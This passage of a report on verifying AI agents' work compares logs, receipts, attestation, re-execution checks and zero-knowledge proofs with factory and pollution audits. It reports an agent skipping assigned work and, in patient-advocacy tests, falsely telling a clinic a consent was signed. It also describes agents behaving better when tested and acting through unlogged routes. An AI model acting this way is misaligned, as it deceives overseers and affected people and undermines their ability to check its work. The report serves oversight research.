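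A toy version shows how this exposes an edit. Each entry is the number of a file the agent opened. Each fingerprint is the previous fingerprint times 31, plus the file number, reduced to its remainder after dividing by 997. The starting value is 1. The agent opens contract 17, customer record 204, contract 18 and contract 19. Later, the provider changes the second entry to contract 20.

| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | Edited log | Recomputed fingerprint |
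|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract 17 | 48 | Contract 17 | 48 |
| 2 | Customer record 204 | 695 | Contract 20 | 511 |
| 3 | Contract 18 | 626 | Contract 18 | 904 |
| 4 | Contract 19 | 482 | Contract 19 | 127 |

If the provider changes only the entry, an auditor who redoes the sum gets 511 where the log has 695. If the provider also recomputes the later fingerprints, the edited log is consistent but ends in 127. A firm that received 482 at the end of the run then knows the log has changed. The firm only needs to keep that one number somewhere the provider can't reach.

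Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a full version for agents, described in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their software combines the fingerprints of every 100 entries into one and posts it to a public blockchain, so companies don't have to agree on who keeps the record before a dispute arises. Each entry takes about 48 microseconds longer to record and uses 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 in a plain log. They estimate that posting the fingerprints for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network. If the contract review produced 60 entries, the software would add about three milliseconds in total.

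The team then tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because no later fingerprint depended on that entry, but grouping the entries exposed those changes too. Only the posted fingerprints exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log.

The design also eases the privacy problem of log audits. Each entry has its own encryption key, so a company can show an auditor three entries without revealing the other thousand.

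A chain preserves whatever the recorder wrote, including false entries. It also can't show that every action reached the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. The customer therefore still has to trust whoever controlled the recorder during the run.

### Receipts from the services an agent contacts

When an agent opens a file on someone else's system, that system handles the request and can make its own record. Figuera's design, called Sello, works like this:

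1. The owner, meaning the person or firm the agent works for, gives the agent a signed access token that contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The agent presents the token with its request. The service checks the token and carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, whether it succeeded, and hashes of the request and the reply.
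4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log that exposes later changes.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts that belong to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The receipt contains hashes instead of the data, so an owner who wants to know what the agent read needs a copy of the data to compare against the hashes. The service takes about 0.45 milliseconds to compute a receipt, not counting the time to publish it, and each receipt is 467 bytes. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

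In the contract example, the firm owns the drive, so its own access records would serve the same purpose as receipts. Receipts are more useful when the agent contacts someone else's service, such as a credit-checking company. The provider can't forge that company's signature. But the owner has to trust that the company isn't colluding with the provider, and has to trust whoever maintains the list of services' keys.

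A missing receipt may mean that the agent did nothing, or that it used a service that doesn't issue receipts. The public log could also return only ten of the twenty genuine receipts it holds. Figuera suggests that owners who need the full set could download the entire log, have services publish to several logs, or require the log's operator to sign a statement that the answer is complete.

The bigger obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026, admitting that services currently have no reason to issue these receipts. Regulators could require receipts, or payment systems could settle only purchases that have one.

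### Hardware attestation

A receipt shows what request arrived, but not which software sent it. Hardware attestation can provide that information. As a machine starts, a chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the result with a protected key. A checker compares the signed hash with the hash of a version that experts have inspected. If they match, the checker knows which software the machine loaded without taking the operator's word for it.

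Google's Private AI Compute already gives a machine its credentials only after the machine's attestation matches Google's internal reference values, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article by the technology company noze. This protects Google against a tampered machine, but a customer who wants protection against Google would also need the reference values and a way to inspect the software behind them. Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a similar scheme in 2025, which they described as an early sketch.

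The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its keys and its firmware. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the H100 chip's protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Song adds that attestation ties customers to particular graphics chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs, though noze describes a Google design that covers a TPU platform.

For agents, the best place for attestation may be the gateway that every tool call passes through. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose having a checker confirm that the gateway runs an unmodified version of the recording software, instead of trusting the operator not to switch it off. This would narrow the completeness gap in hash-chained logs, but they have not built it. Even an unmodified gateway, if it only records, would let the agent open the customer records and log the access accurately.

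### Running the model again

A record of an agent's requests does not show which model generated them, so a provider that charges for its best model could have used a cheaper one. Running the advertised model on the same input and comparing the outputs is an unreliable check, because the same model often produces different outputs from the same input.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions, and their order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens comes next, and the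 rest of the text may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model, given one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different answers.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, allows for this. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the provider and the checker first agree on a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The checker then feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This is faster than generating the answer again, and one differing token doesn't throw off the rest, because the checker follows the provider's text throughout. At each position, the checker calculates a total for every possible token:

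total = model's score + temperature × seeded random number.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice. The checker would have picked the token with the highest total. It subtracts the total of the provider's token from this highest total. If the totals were 5.10 and 5.08, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious.

To set the tolerance, the checker runs the approved model on several trusted machines and measures the gaps that honest runs produce. It then averages the provider's gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is larger than honest variation would explain. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated the method at a setting that would falsely flag 1% of honest batches.

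In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Storing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) with 4 bits each instead of 16 makes the model cheaper to run, and the method detected this change almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler reduction in the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one model on mixed hardware, legitimate variation was large enough to hide a small change in temperature. One legitimate software implementation differed from the others about as much as the working-memory reduction did, so the customer also has to decide how much variation still counts as the same model.

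Activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token, give a stronger signal. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions. The checker then reruns the model on the text and compares the activations. Activation-DiFR compresses all the activations at one point in the model into a few numbers, and it detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. But matching activations show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated the text.

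All these checks require the weights, the full text the model processed and a machine able to run the model. Token-DiFR also needs the seed. Anyone can get the weights of a freely downloadable model, but Song points out that customers of a closed model never have them and can't see its hidden instructions or reasoning. They would need an auditor whom the provider trusts with all of this.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the checker's work. The provider commits to a fingerprint of its activations during the run and later answers questions about selected layers. On LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and checking took 0.12% as long as the run. The guarantee is statistical and depends on which layers the checker asks about.

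### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the need for this, since a user today can't tell whether an answer came from the advertised model or from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted.

Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses a separate proof for each layer of a language model. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each layer, the provider then proves that the output follows from the input and the committed weights. Further fingerprints tie each layer's output to the next layer's input, the first input to the prompt, and the last output to the answer. If all the proofs and fingerprints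 check out, the committed model produced this answer from this prompt.

These proofs express the arithmetic as equations between polynomials, which can be tested at random points without redoing the arithmetic. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable can agree at no more than *d* points, so a false equation will almost certainly fail at a point drawn from an enormous range. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of accepting a false proof at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹. To hide the weights as well, the provider has to mask the values that the proof would otherwise reveal.

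| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | About 14 minutes for one pass (projected) | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 | Yes |
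| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 65 minutes for 152 tokens | Yes |

The times do not rank the systems, because the hardware and the statements proved differ. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. The estimate assumes a separate pass for every token, but later systems prove a whole text at once, so comparing them with it overstates progress since 2024. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

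Technical proof still has a high overhead. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Song gives 71 to 93 times, measured against the time an ordinary server needs to process the same text in one pass. FlashProve is Anthropic's system, and FlashProve-Next is Song's independent project. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default certifies only the model's most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but with a looser test.

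Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable does not hide the weights, so Solberg recommends it for freely downloadable models. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving the 500,000 tokens of the honest contract review would cost about $7.80, more than the $5 the firm pays for the review. The agent would also have to work in smaller pieces, since Solberg only tested texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

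Rounding is a problem here too, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. Sable replaces the original Qwen2.5 model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the two agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The provider has to serve the whole-number version to customers for the proof to apply to the model they used.

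Song considers this the main flaw in such systems, apart from their cost. FlashProve-Next leaves the ordinary model running, records its internal values, and afterwards proves that a random sample of its calculations falls within the expected rounding error. If a share *σ* of the computation is bad, *k* random samples catch at least one bad piece with probability

1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ.

If half the computation is bad, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 0.5¹⁰⁵, or about one in 4 × 10³¹. Song needs the chance to be this small because a provider might make a vast number of attempts. Three groups of 105 samples, 315 in all, check different parts of the work. This should catch a provider that routes an entire request to a cheaper model, but the default guarantee does not cover cheating that affects less than half of the computation. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about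 6.6 times as much proving.

Song's 65-minute proof ran on a consumer graphics card. A version with a weaker guarantee took about seven and a half minutes on a larger card. Both used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the time and hardware needed for a complete proof for a large commercial model are still unknown.

### Proof that the model ran is not proof that it obeyed

Solberg writes the claim that such a proof supports as

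*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *y* is the model's output, *W* its weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random seed. In the contract review, the instruction to open all 50 files is part of *x*. Suppose the model reads 12 contracts and then writes the finished table instead of asking for the thirteenth. That table is *y*. Anyone who ran the same weights on the same prompt with the same seed would get the same table, apart from rounding, so the proof is valid. It shows that the table is what this model produces from this input, and this model disobeys.

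Anthropic could likewise, in principle, have attached a valid proof to every message in the patient-advocacy runs in which Claude Opus 5 skipped consent. Song says the proofs do not cover a model's decision to shorten its own reasoning or the truth of what outside tools return. If a tool supplies the wrong contract, the proof shows only that the model processed that contract correctly.

These proofs therefore protect a customer mainly against a dishonest provider. To detect a disobedient agent, someone still has to compare a reliable record with the rule. The requests in the model's proven outputs could serve as that record. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future systems could prove that an action complied with a policy without revealing its contents. That would work only for rules that a program can check.

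The methods can complement one another. Receipts can confirm what the tools returned, a proof can confirm what the model did with those results, and a hash chain can establish the order of events. The table shows what each method can confirm about an agent's work.

| Method | Data accessed | Resources consumed | Shortcuts taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained log | Exposes later changes to the recorded accesses, but not accesses that nobody recorded | Exposes later changes to a recorded token count, but not a count that was wrong from the start | Preserves the recorded steps; a missing step may have been skipped or just not recorded |
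| Service-signed receipts | Confirm requests to services that issue receipts | Confirm calls to those services, but not tokens | Confirm that a required call took place, but not that the agent used the reply |
| Hardware attestation | Helps if the attested software records or blocks every access | Helps if the attested software counts the tokens | Shows which software the machine loaded; that software must still record the agent's steps |
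| Re-execution and activation fingerprints | Do not show what happened outside the model | Can expose a cheaper model; a checker with the hidden text can also count its tokens | Can expose a provider's shortcuts in computing, but not an agent's decision to skip work |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Can cover the text that entered the model, but not where it came from | Can tie a reported token count to hidden text if the proof covers both, but not show that the tokens were needed | Can expose a provider's shortcuts in the computation they cover, but not an agent's decision to skip work |

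## Whether outside auditors find what is hidden: the record on labor

A customer who can't read a log or check a proof has to rely on someone who can. Clothing retailers have had a similar problem for decades. They can't tell from a shirt whether the person who sewed it earned the legal wage or worked behind a locked door, so they send private inspectors, called social auditors, into their suppliers' factories.

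### Two days in a factory

A retailer usually has a code of conduct covering matters such as child labor, working hours, wages and fire safety, and it writes this code into its contracts with suppliers. An auditing firm then checks the factory against the code. At the large auditing firm whose records Short, Toffel and Hugill studied in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), the buyer nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and whether the buyer or the supplier would pay. A factory that wants a certificate can also order an audit itself and show the result to all its customers. In some schemes, the factory chooses the auditor.

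Factory audits are short. For *Silenced*, an investigation of wages in Pakistan, Bryher and Kettell (2026) interviewed representatives of three auditing firms. One described an audit of two person-days, with two or three hours spent interviewing workers inside the factory during working hours. Auditors compare the interviews with the factory's documents and what they see on the floor. They then go through their findings with the managers, who may contest every one, sometimes for hours. The report goes to the buyer, which discusses it with the supplier. Workers and the public usually don't see it.

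Auditors visit factories often. A manager at a Pakistani textile group said that one of its plants had been in audit for 220 of the previous 365 days.

### What changes the number of violations

Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Every factory had at least two audits, so the team could compare audits of the same factory. It also adjusted for the year, the size of the audit team and the number of earlier audits.

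| Audit | Compared with | Violations reported |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent paid | Buyer paid | 8% fewer |
| One auditor had visited before | Nobody had | 4% fewer |
| All-female team | All-male team | 6% more |
| Mixed team | All-male team | 7% more |
| Best-trained auditor had taken one more course | One course fewer | 2% more |

Each effect is small, but the researchers' statistical model multiplies them. By its estimate, an all-male audit team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would report about 17% fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the buyer. Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories are women, and that they speak more openly to other women. Returning auditors may keep looking where they looked last time, or may have become friendly with the managers.

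These figures count only the violations that auditors recorded. Nobody reinspected the factories to find out how many there really were, and the percentages in the table could be the same even if every team had missed nine out of ten. Nobody randomly assigned who paid for the audits either, as economists later did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors also reported fewer violations with each visit, with 2.8 fewer at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. The factories may have fixed their problems, or they may have learned what auditors look for.

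### A certificate and a fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Pakistan's Garment Workers Need a Safety Accord* (2019). Weeks earlier, social auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a nonprofit's standard for working conditions. Short and colleagues report that locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of the standard, trapped some workers.

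The hidden facts in this case were fairly easy to find. An auditor can discover a locked exit by pushing on the door, and blocked or locked exits were a standard item on the checklist of the firm that Short and colleagues studied. Managers could have unlocked the doors for the visit and locked them again afterwards, in which case even a careful auditor would have found nothing wrong with them. Bars on a window are harder to remove for a day, so better auditors would catch them, but catching the locked doors might require someone who is there on other days. Workers in the building presumably knew which doors would open.

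Other factories have prepared for auditors in similar ways. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), which collects evidence from India, Malaysia and Myanmar, explains that some suppliers deceive auditors because they have a strong incentive to pass. Labor recruiters may also hide abuses from the supplier, so even an honest factory owner can mislead an auditor. A study of factories in Karachi and Faisalabad, reported in the newspaper Dawn, describes managers cleaning the workspace, handing out masks and gloves, and hanging banners about the minimum wage before an audit. One auditor told Bryher and Kettell that factories often stall the team in the opening meeting while temporary workers leave by the back door.

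### Whom the audit serves

LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017) argue in *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* that better training would not fix this. They interviewed people in the industry, focusing on consumer goods made in China. In their view, retailers shape what auditors examine and use the results to protect their business and make private self-regulation look legitimate. Auditors cannot make a factory open a locked door or drawer, and they cannot protect workers who talk. They report in confidence to the client.

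Government inspectors can often impose fines or start prosecutions, and their findings are often public. But an employer may never be inspected. LeBaron and colleagues cite an estimate that an American employer would have to operate for 1,000 years to have even a 1% chance of an audit by federal labor inspectors. Human Rights Watch, drawing on 20 experienced auditors and 23 clothing industry experts, concluded that conflicts of interest and loopholes make social audits inadequate.

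The auditors whom Bryher and Kettell interviewed conceded much of this. But they said that an audit still gives a brand some idea of where the risks are, and that a second or third visit often finds things the first one missed. One said that audits are helpful but need other checks beside them. LeBaron and colleagues accept that some studies have found limited and uneven improvements.

### Wages in Pakistan

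*Silenced* draws on interviews with 255 workers from eight export factories. Local advocates whom the workers trusted interviewed them away from the workplace in the first half of 2025. Of these workers, 80% had no copy of a contract. Only 6% took home less than the minimum wage for unskilled work, but 65% earned less than the law required for their skill level and hours.

One cutter's pay shows how an audit can miss underpayment. She took home 38,000 rupees a month, which was above the 37,000 minimum for unskilled workers. But the minimum for a cutter was 39,088, and she worked six hours of overtime a week, for which the law required double pay, so she should have received 48,860 rupees. An auditor would need her correct job category and her real hours to see that she was missing more than a fifth of what she was owed.

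Factory records may omit hours that people worked. Some workers said managers made them clock out at the end of the shift and return to work unrecorded. Others refused to sign overtime consent forms, but agreed to let their supervisor sign for them after a manager threatened them. The auditors said they often sense such things but need a document before they can report them. Certification schemes may allow only a yes or no answer, so auditors cannot record a suspicion. One auditor said factories file complaints, or even call the police, when auditors try to check bank transfers on workers' phones.

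The survey has its own limits. Its publisher, Labour Behind the Label, campaigns for garment workers. Legal-aid centres chose the factories partly because they could reach the workers, and lawyers can dispute which minimum wage applies to which job. But the share of underpaid workers ranged from 7% at one factory to 93% at another, which is hard to explain if workers simply complained about everything.

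Twelve brands responded in some depth, and they disagreed. Levi's and Lidl said that other assessments had not confirmed the findings. Carrefour commissioned its own survey of workers, which supported the findings. Next reported that a joint investigation had found one supplier, US Apparel, compliant, although attendance and payroll records were inconsistent. H&M, which buys from the same factory, reported gaps in pay there, followed by three months of back pay, which Bryher and Kettell could not verify. Brands also reported that several factories had issued the missing contracts and corrected their overtime calculations. None of the brands set out a concrete plan for dealing with harassment and intimidation. Audits seem most useful for problems that documents can both prove and fix, such as missing contracts.

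### Dormitories in Jordan

Many garment workers in Jordan are migrants who live in dormitories linked to their factories. Social audits miss restrictive and unsafe conditions in these dormitories, according to a University of Nottingham study reported by the Business and Human Rights Centre in *Jordan*. The study used maps that the workers made themselves (Ndure, 2026, *Report reveals hidden cost of Jordan's garment industry*). Earlier drawings from a Nottingham project, which accompany Jadaliyya's *We Escape to the Roof to Breathe*, show overcrowding and surveillance.

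Jordan also has inspections. Since 2010, garment factories that export under its trade agreement with the United States have had to take part in Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization. Its *2025 BWJ Annual Report* describes tangible improvements in safety, personnel management and migrants' rights. Researchers writing in El Obrero agree that recruitment practices improved, but they found the foundations of the system largely unchanged. For example, the only recognised union for garment workers often sides with employers.

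Short and colleagues left rules on dormitories and union rights out of their counts because auditors do not apply them the same way everywhere. An audit can therefore be accurate about the factory floor and still miss conditions in the dormitories.

### Tesco, Intertek and the workers of V.K. Garment

The auditing firm Intertek inspected V.K. Garment, which made clothes for Tesco in Mae Sot, Thailand. IBTimes UK reports in *Workers Making Tesco Clothing Say They Worked 99-Hour Weeks* (2026) that 129 Burmese migrants say they worked up to 99 hours a week for as little as £4 a day. The Worker Rights Consortium, an American organisation that investigates factories, alleges that Tesco and Intertek knew of abuses there. Singsit (2026) reports in *WRC accuses Tesco and Intertek of hiding forced labour at Thai supplier* that in November 2026 the consortium accused both companies of undermining the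 workers' efforts to obtain a remedy.

Labour Behind the Label's *Intertek and the failures of social auditing* quotes a worker who says that the audit team promised to protect those who talked, and that managers dismissed those workers after the auditors left. When the allegations became public in 2022, Tesco called them incredibly serious and said it would have dropped the supplier immediately if it had identified such problems at the time. As of late November 2026, the High Court in London had not yet decided whether the claims could go ahead in England, so it had not tested any of these accounts.

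The lawsuits have at least made many audit documents public. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) contrasts these documents with what workers told journalists. It examines this case and two other disputes over unpaid wages or severance, all dating from 2020 and unresolved in June 2025. In each, an independent investigation had finished before anyone commissioned the auditing firm. The group accuses the firms of obscuring the facts and shielding companies from liability. If that is right, the later audits served to contest a complaint that someone else had already investigated.

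### Contracts, complaints and publicity

Some investigations end with workers getting their money. The Worker Rights Consortium worked with a Target supplier in Guatemala to secure nearly $6 million for more than 750 workers, or about $8,000 each (Singsit, *WRC secures $6m back pay for garment workers in Guatemala*, 2026). In Taiwan, textile suppliers and some of their buyers are repaying almost $6 million in recruitment fees to migrant workers after a published investigation (Transparentem, *On the Mend*, 2026). More than $4 million had reached the workers by July.

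The Consortium interviews workers away from the factory, publishes its findings, and takes no commissions from the companies involved. Publicity and independence help, but a company can still refuse to pay. The Consortium also investigated V.K. Garment, and those workers are still in court.

Two arrangements go further by giving the workers' side a contract it can enforce. One is the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement that many global retailers signed after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,100 factory workers. Short and colleagues recount that the retailers committed hundreds of millions of dollars to fire safety and structural repairs. Unions were also parties to the Accord and could take a brand to arbitration. The Accord sent its own engineers, published what they found at each factory, and took safety complaints from workers. Brands had to stop buying from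 factories that refused to make repairs.

The Fair Food Program, which began in Florida's tomato fields, has a similar structure. Large buyers sign contracts with the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, and agree not to buy from growers the program has suspended. Workers can call a complaint line at any hour, and a separate body investigates the complaints and audits the farms.

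An ordinary code of conduct is also part of a contract, but only the buyer can enforce it, and the buyer may prefer to get cheap clothes and avoid trouble. Workers also need protection when they complain. Workers at a factory in Lahore told Bryher and Kettell that about 50 colleagues asked together for a larger bonus in January 2026 and that the factory dismissed the whole section the next day. Elsewhere, workers described complaint boxes placed under security cameras.

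Both the Accord and the Fair Food Program introduced these features together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The Accord also dealt mainly with wiring, exits and concrete, which an engineer can inspect. Its record is therefore weaker evidence about forced overtime, and weaker still about what an AI agent read.

### Who could complain about an agent

Auditors of AI agents have some large advantages over auditors of factories. They can read the full log, give the agent the same task a hundred times, or leave a folder it should not open within reach and see whether it opens it. The agent also doesn't risk losing its job by telling the truth, as a factory worker might.

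A provider that knows which account belongs to the auditor could still stage the results by routing that account's tasks to a better model or a stricter harness, so auditors should test through ordinary customer accounts that the provider cannot recognise. Even without the provider's help, an agent that can tell a test from real work might behave better in the test. An agent that acts through a route its harness does not log is like the worker who clocks out and returns to the sewing machine. The outside tools and secondary agents that an audit of the main agent would leave out are like the Jordanian dormitories.

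The weakest part of the garment audit was its dependence on documents that the factory produced, though workers could contradict them, at least in private. An auditor of an AI agent has almost nothing except the provider's documents, and no one watched the agent work. Records from outside the provider are therefore more valuable than they would be in a factory.

The people a breach affects are the closest match to the workers. In one of the patient-advocacy tests, the agent told a wheelchair clinic that a man had signed a consent when he had not. A real patient could have contradicted this immediately if the clinic had sent him a copy of the statement. The firm's drive could automatically notify customers whenever an agent opens their records. Most people would ignore most notices, but an occasional objection would give an auditor a specific run to examine.

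Outside services could also complain. The clinic saw the request itself, so it does not depend on the provider's log, but it sees only its own part of the job and may not want to accuse someone who brings it business. Employees of the provider or the deployer see more, but like the garment workers, they can lose their jobs for speaking up.

A second AI could read every run and report what looks wrong. It would not fear dismissal, but the provider could change its instructions or switch it off, so someone else would have to operate it. Even then, it would be more like an auditor than a worker who complains, because it would have only the log to go on, whereas the garment workers knew about the hours that the time cards left out.

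To give people somewhere to take complaints, the contract between provider and deployer could follow the Accord and let those affected demand that an outsider read the relevant log. It could also bar the provider from choosing that outsider and require the findings to be published with private details removed. This would work best for opened records and missing consents, where a particular person has a reason to object. With a padded bill, nobody would know to object, because the customer who pays it cannot see the padding and the outside services never see the bill.

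## What makes auditors report truthfully: the record on emissions

Nobody went back to the garment factories to count what the social auditors had missed, so those records can't show how accurate the audit reports were. Pollution audits are easier to check because a second team can measure emissions from the same chimney a few days later. Economists arranged these repeat measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat. They also changed how auditors were hired and paid at about half of the plants, chosen at random.

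### Gujarat's audit market

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, samples its air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Until 2015, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

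The scheme's rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and each team to 15 plants a year, and they let the board strip dishonest auditors of their certificates. But prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use, and its reviews of them were mostly a formality.

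### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants continued under the old system, while 233 had an audit system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
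3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days later. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

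Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old system. The auditors of those plants were not told this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

Those back-checks showed how inaccurate the old reports were. For particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Across eight air and water pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

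Some of that gap might not be the auditors' fault. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters that day and switched them off afterwards. But this would not explain why the back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Those plants had no reason to want a figure worse than the true one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to take a sample.

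Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the average understatement of pollution fell by nearly 70%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still recorded 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

### The same auditors under both systems

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second, so the researchers could test whether the new terms changed how firms reported or just attracted more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new system. Better equipment or staff, paid for by the higher fees, can't explain this difference, because a firm would have used them at all its plants. A stricter version of the comparison, which measures how far each firm's readings were from the back-checks, gives a similar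 result but is not statistically significant because it uses far fewer readings.

So a regulator may not need to find better auditors. In the garment audits, the number of violations reported varied by only a few percent with auditors' training and with who paid for the audit, although nobody there changed all the terms of the auditors' work at once.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubt that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still report falsely. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with some back-checks. And an auditor assigned at random will still skimp on sampling if the fee doesn't cover it.

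Two comparisons suggest the separate effects of paying for accuracy and back-checking. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) compared with the other plants. After the colleges back-checked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately at plants under the old system too. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

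### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

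The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Accurate reports seem to have changed behavior mainly where a plant could expect a serious penalty. According to its own records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit.

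The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

### What Gujarat kept and what it dropped

The pollution board approved the changes in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's consent and took effect only in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a plant, and that each plant pays a fixed fee. The board was still using random assignment in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

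As of 2019, the back-checks were no longer in use, and officials were reviewing the auditors' reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". The brief suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle. Without back-checks, the board also lost its best way of finding out whether the other changes were still working.

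India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 audit reports from large Gujarat plants such as power stations and refineries. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution, describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the board's inspections and from continuous sensors. The mismatches show that the board had several records of the same plants and had not reconciled them. The audit reports were not public, so outsiders could not make the comparison. The mismatches don't prove that the reform failed, because the chapter does not give their size or direction and there is no comparable check from before 2015.

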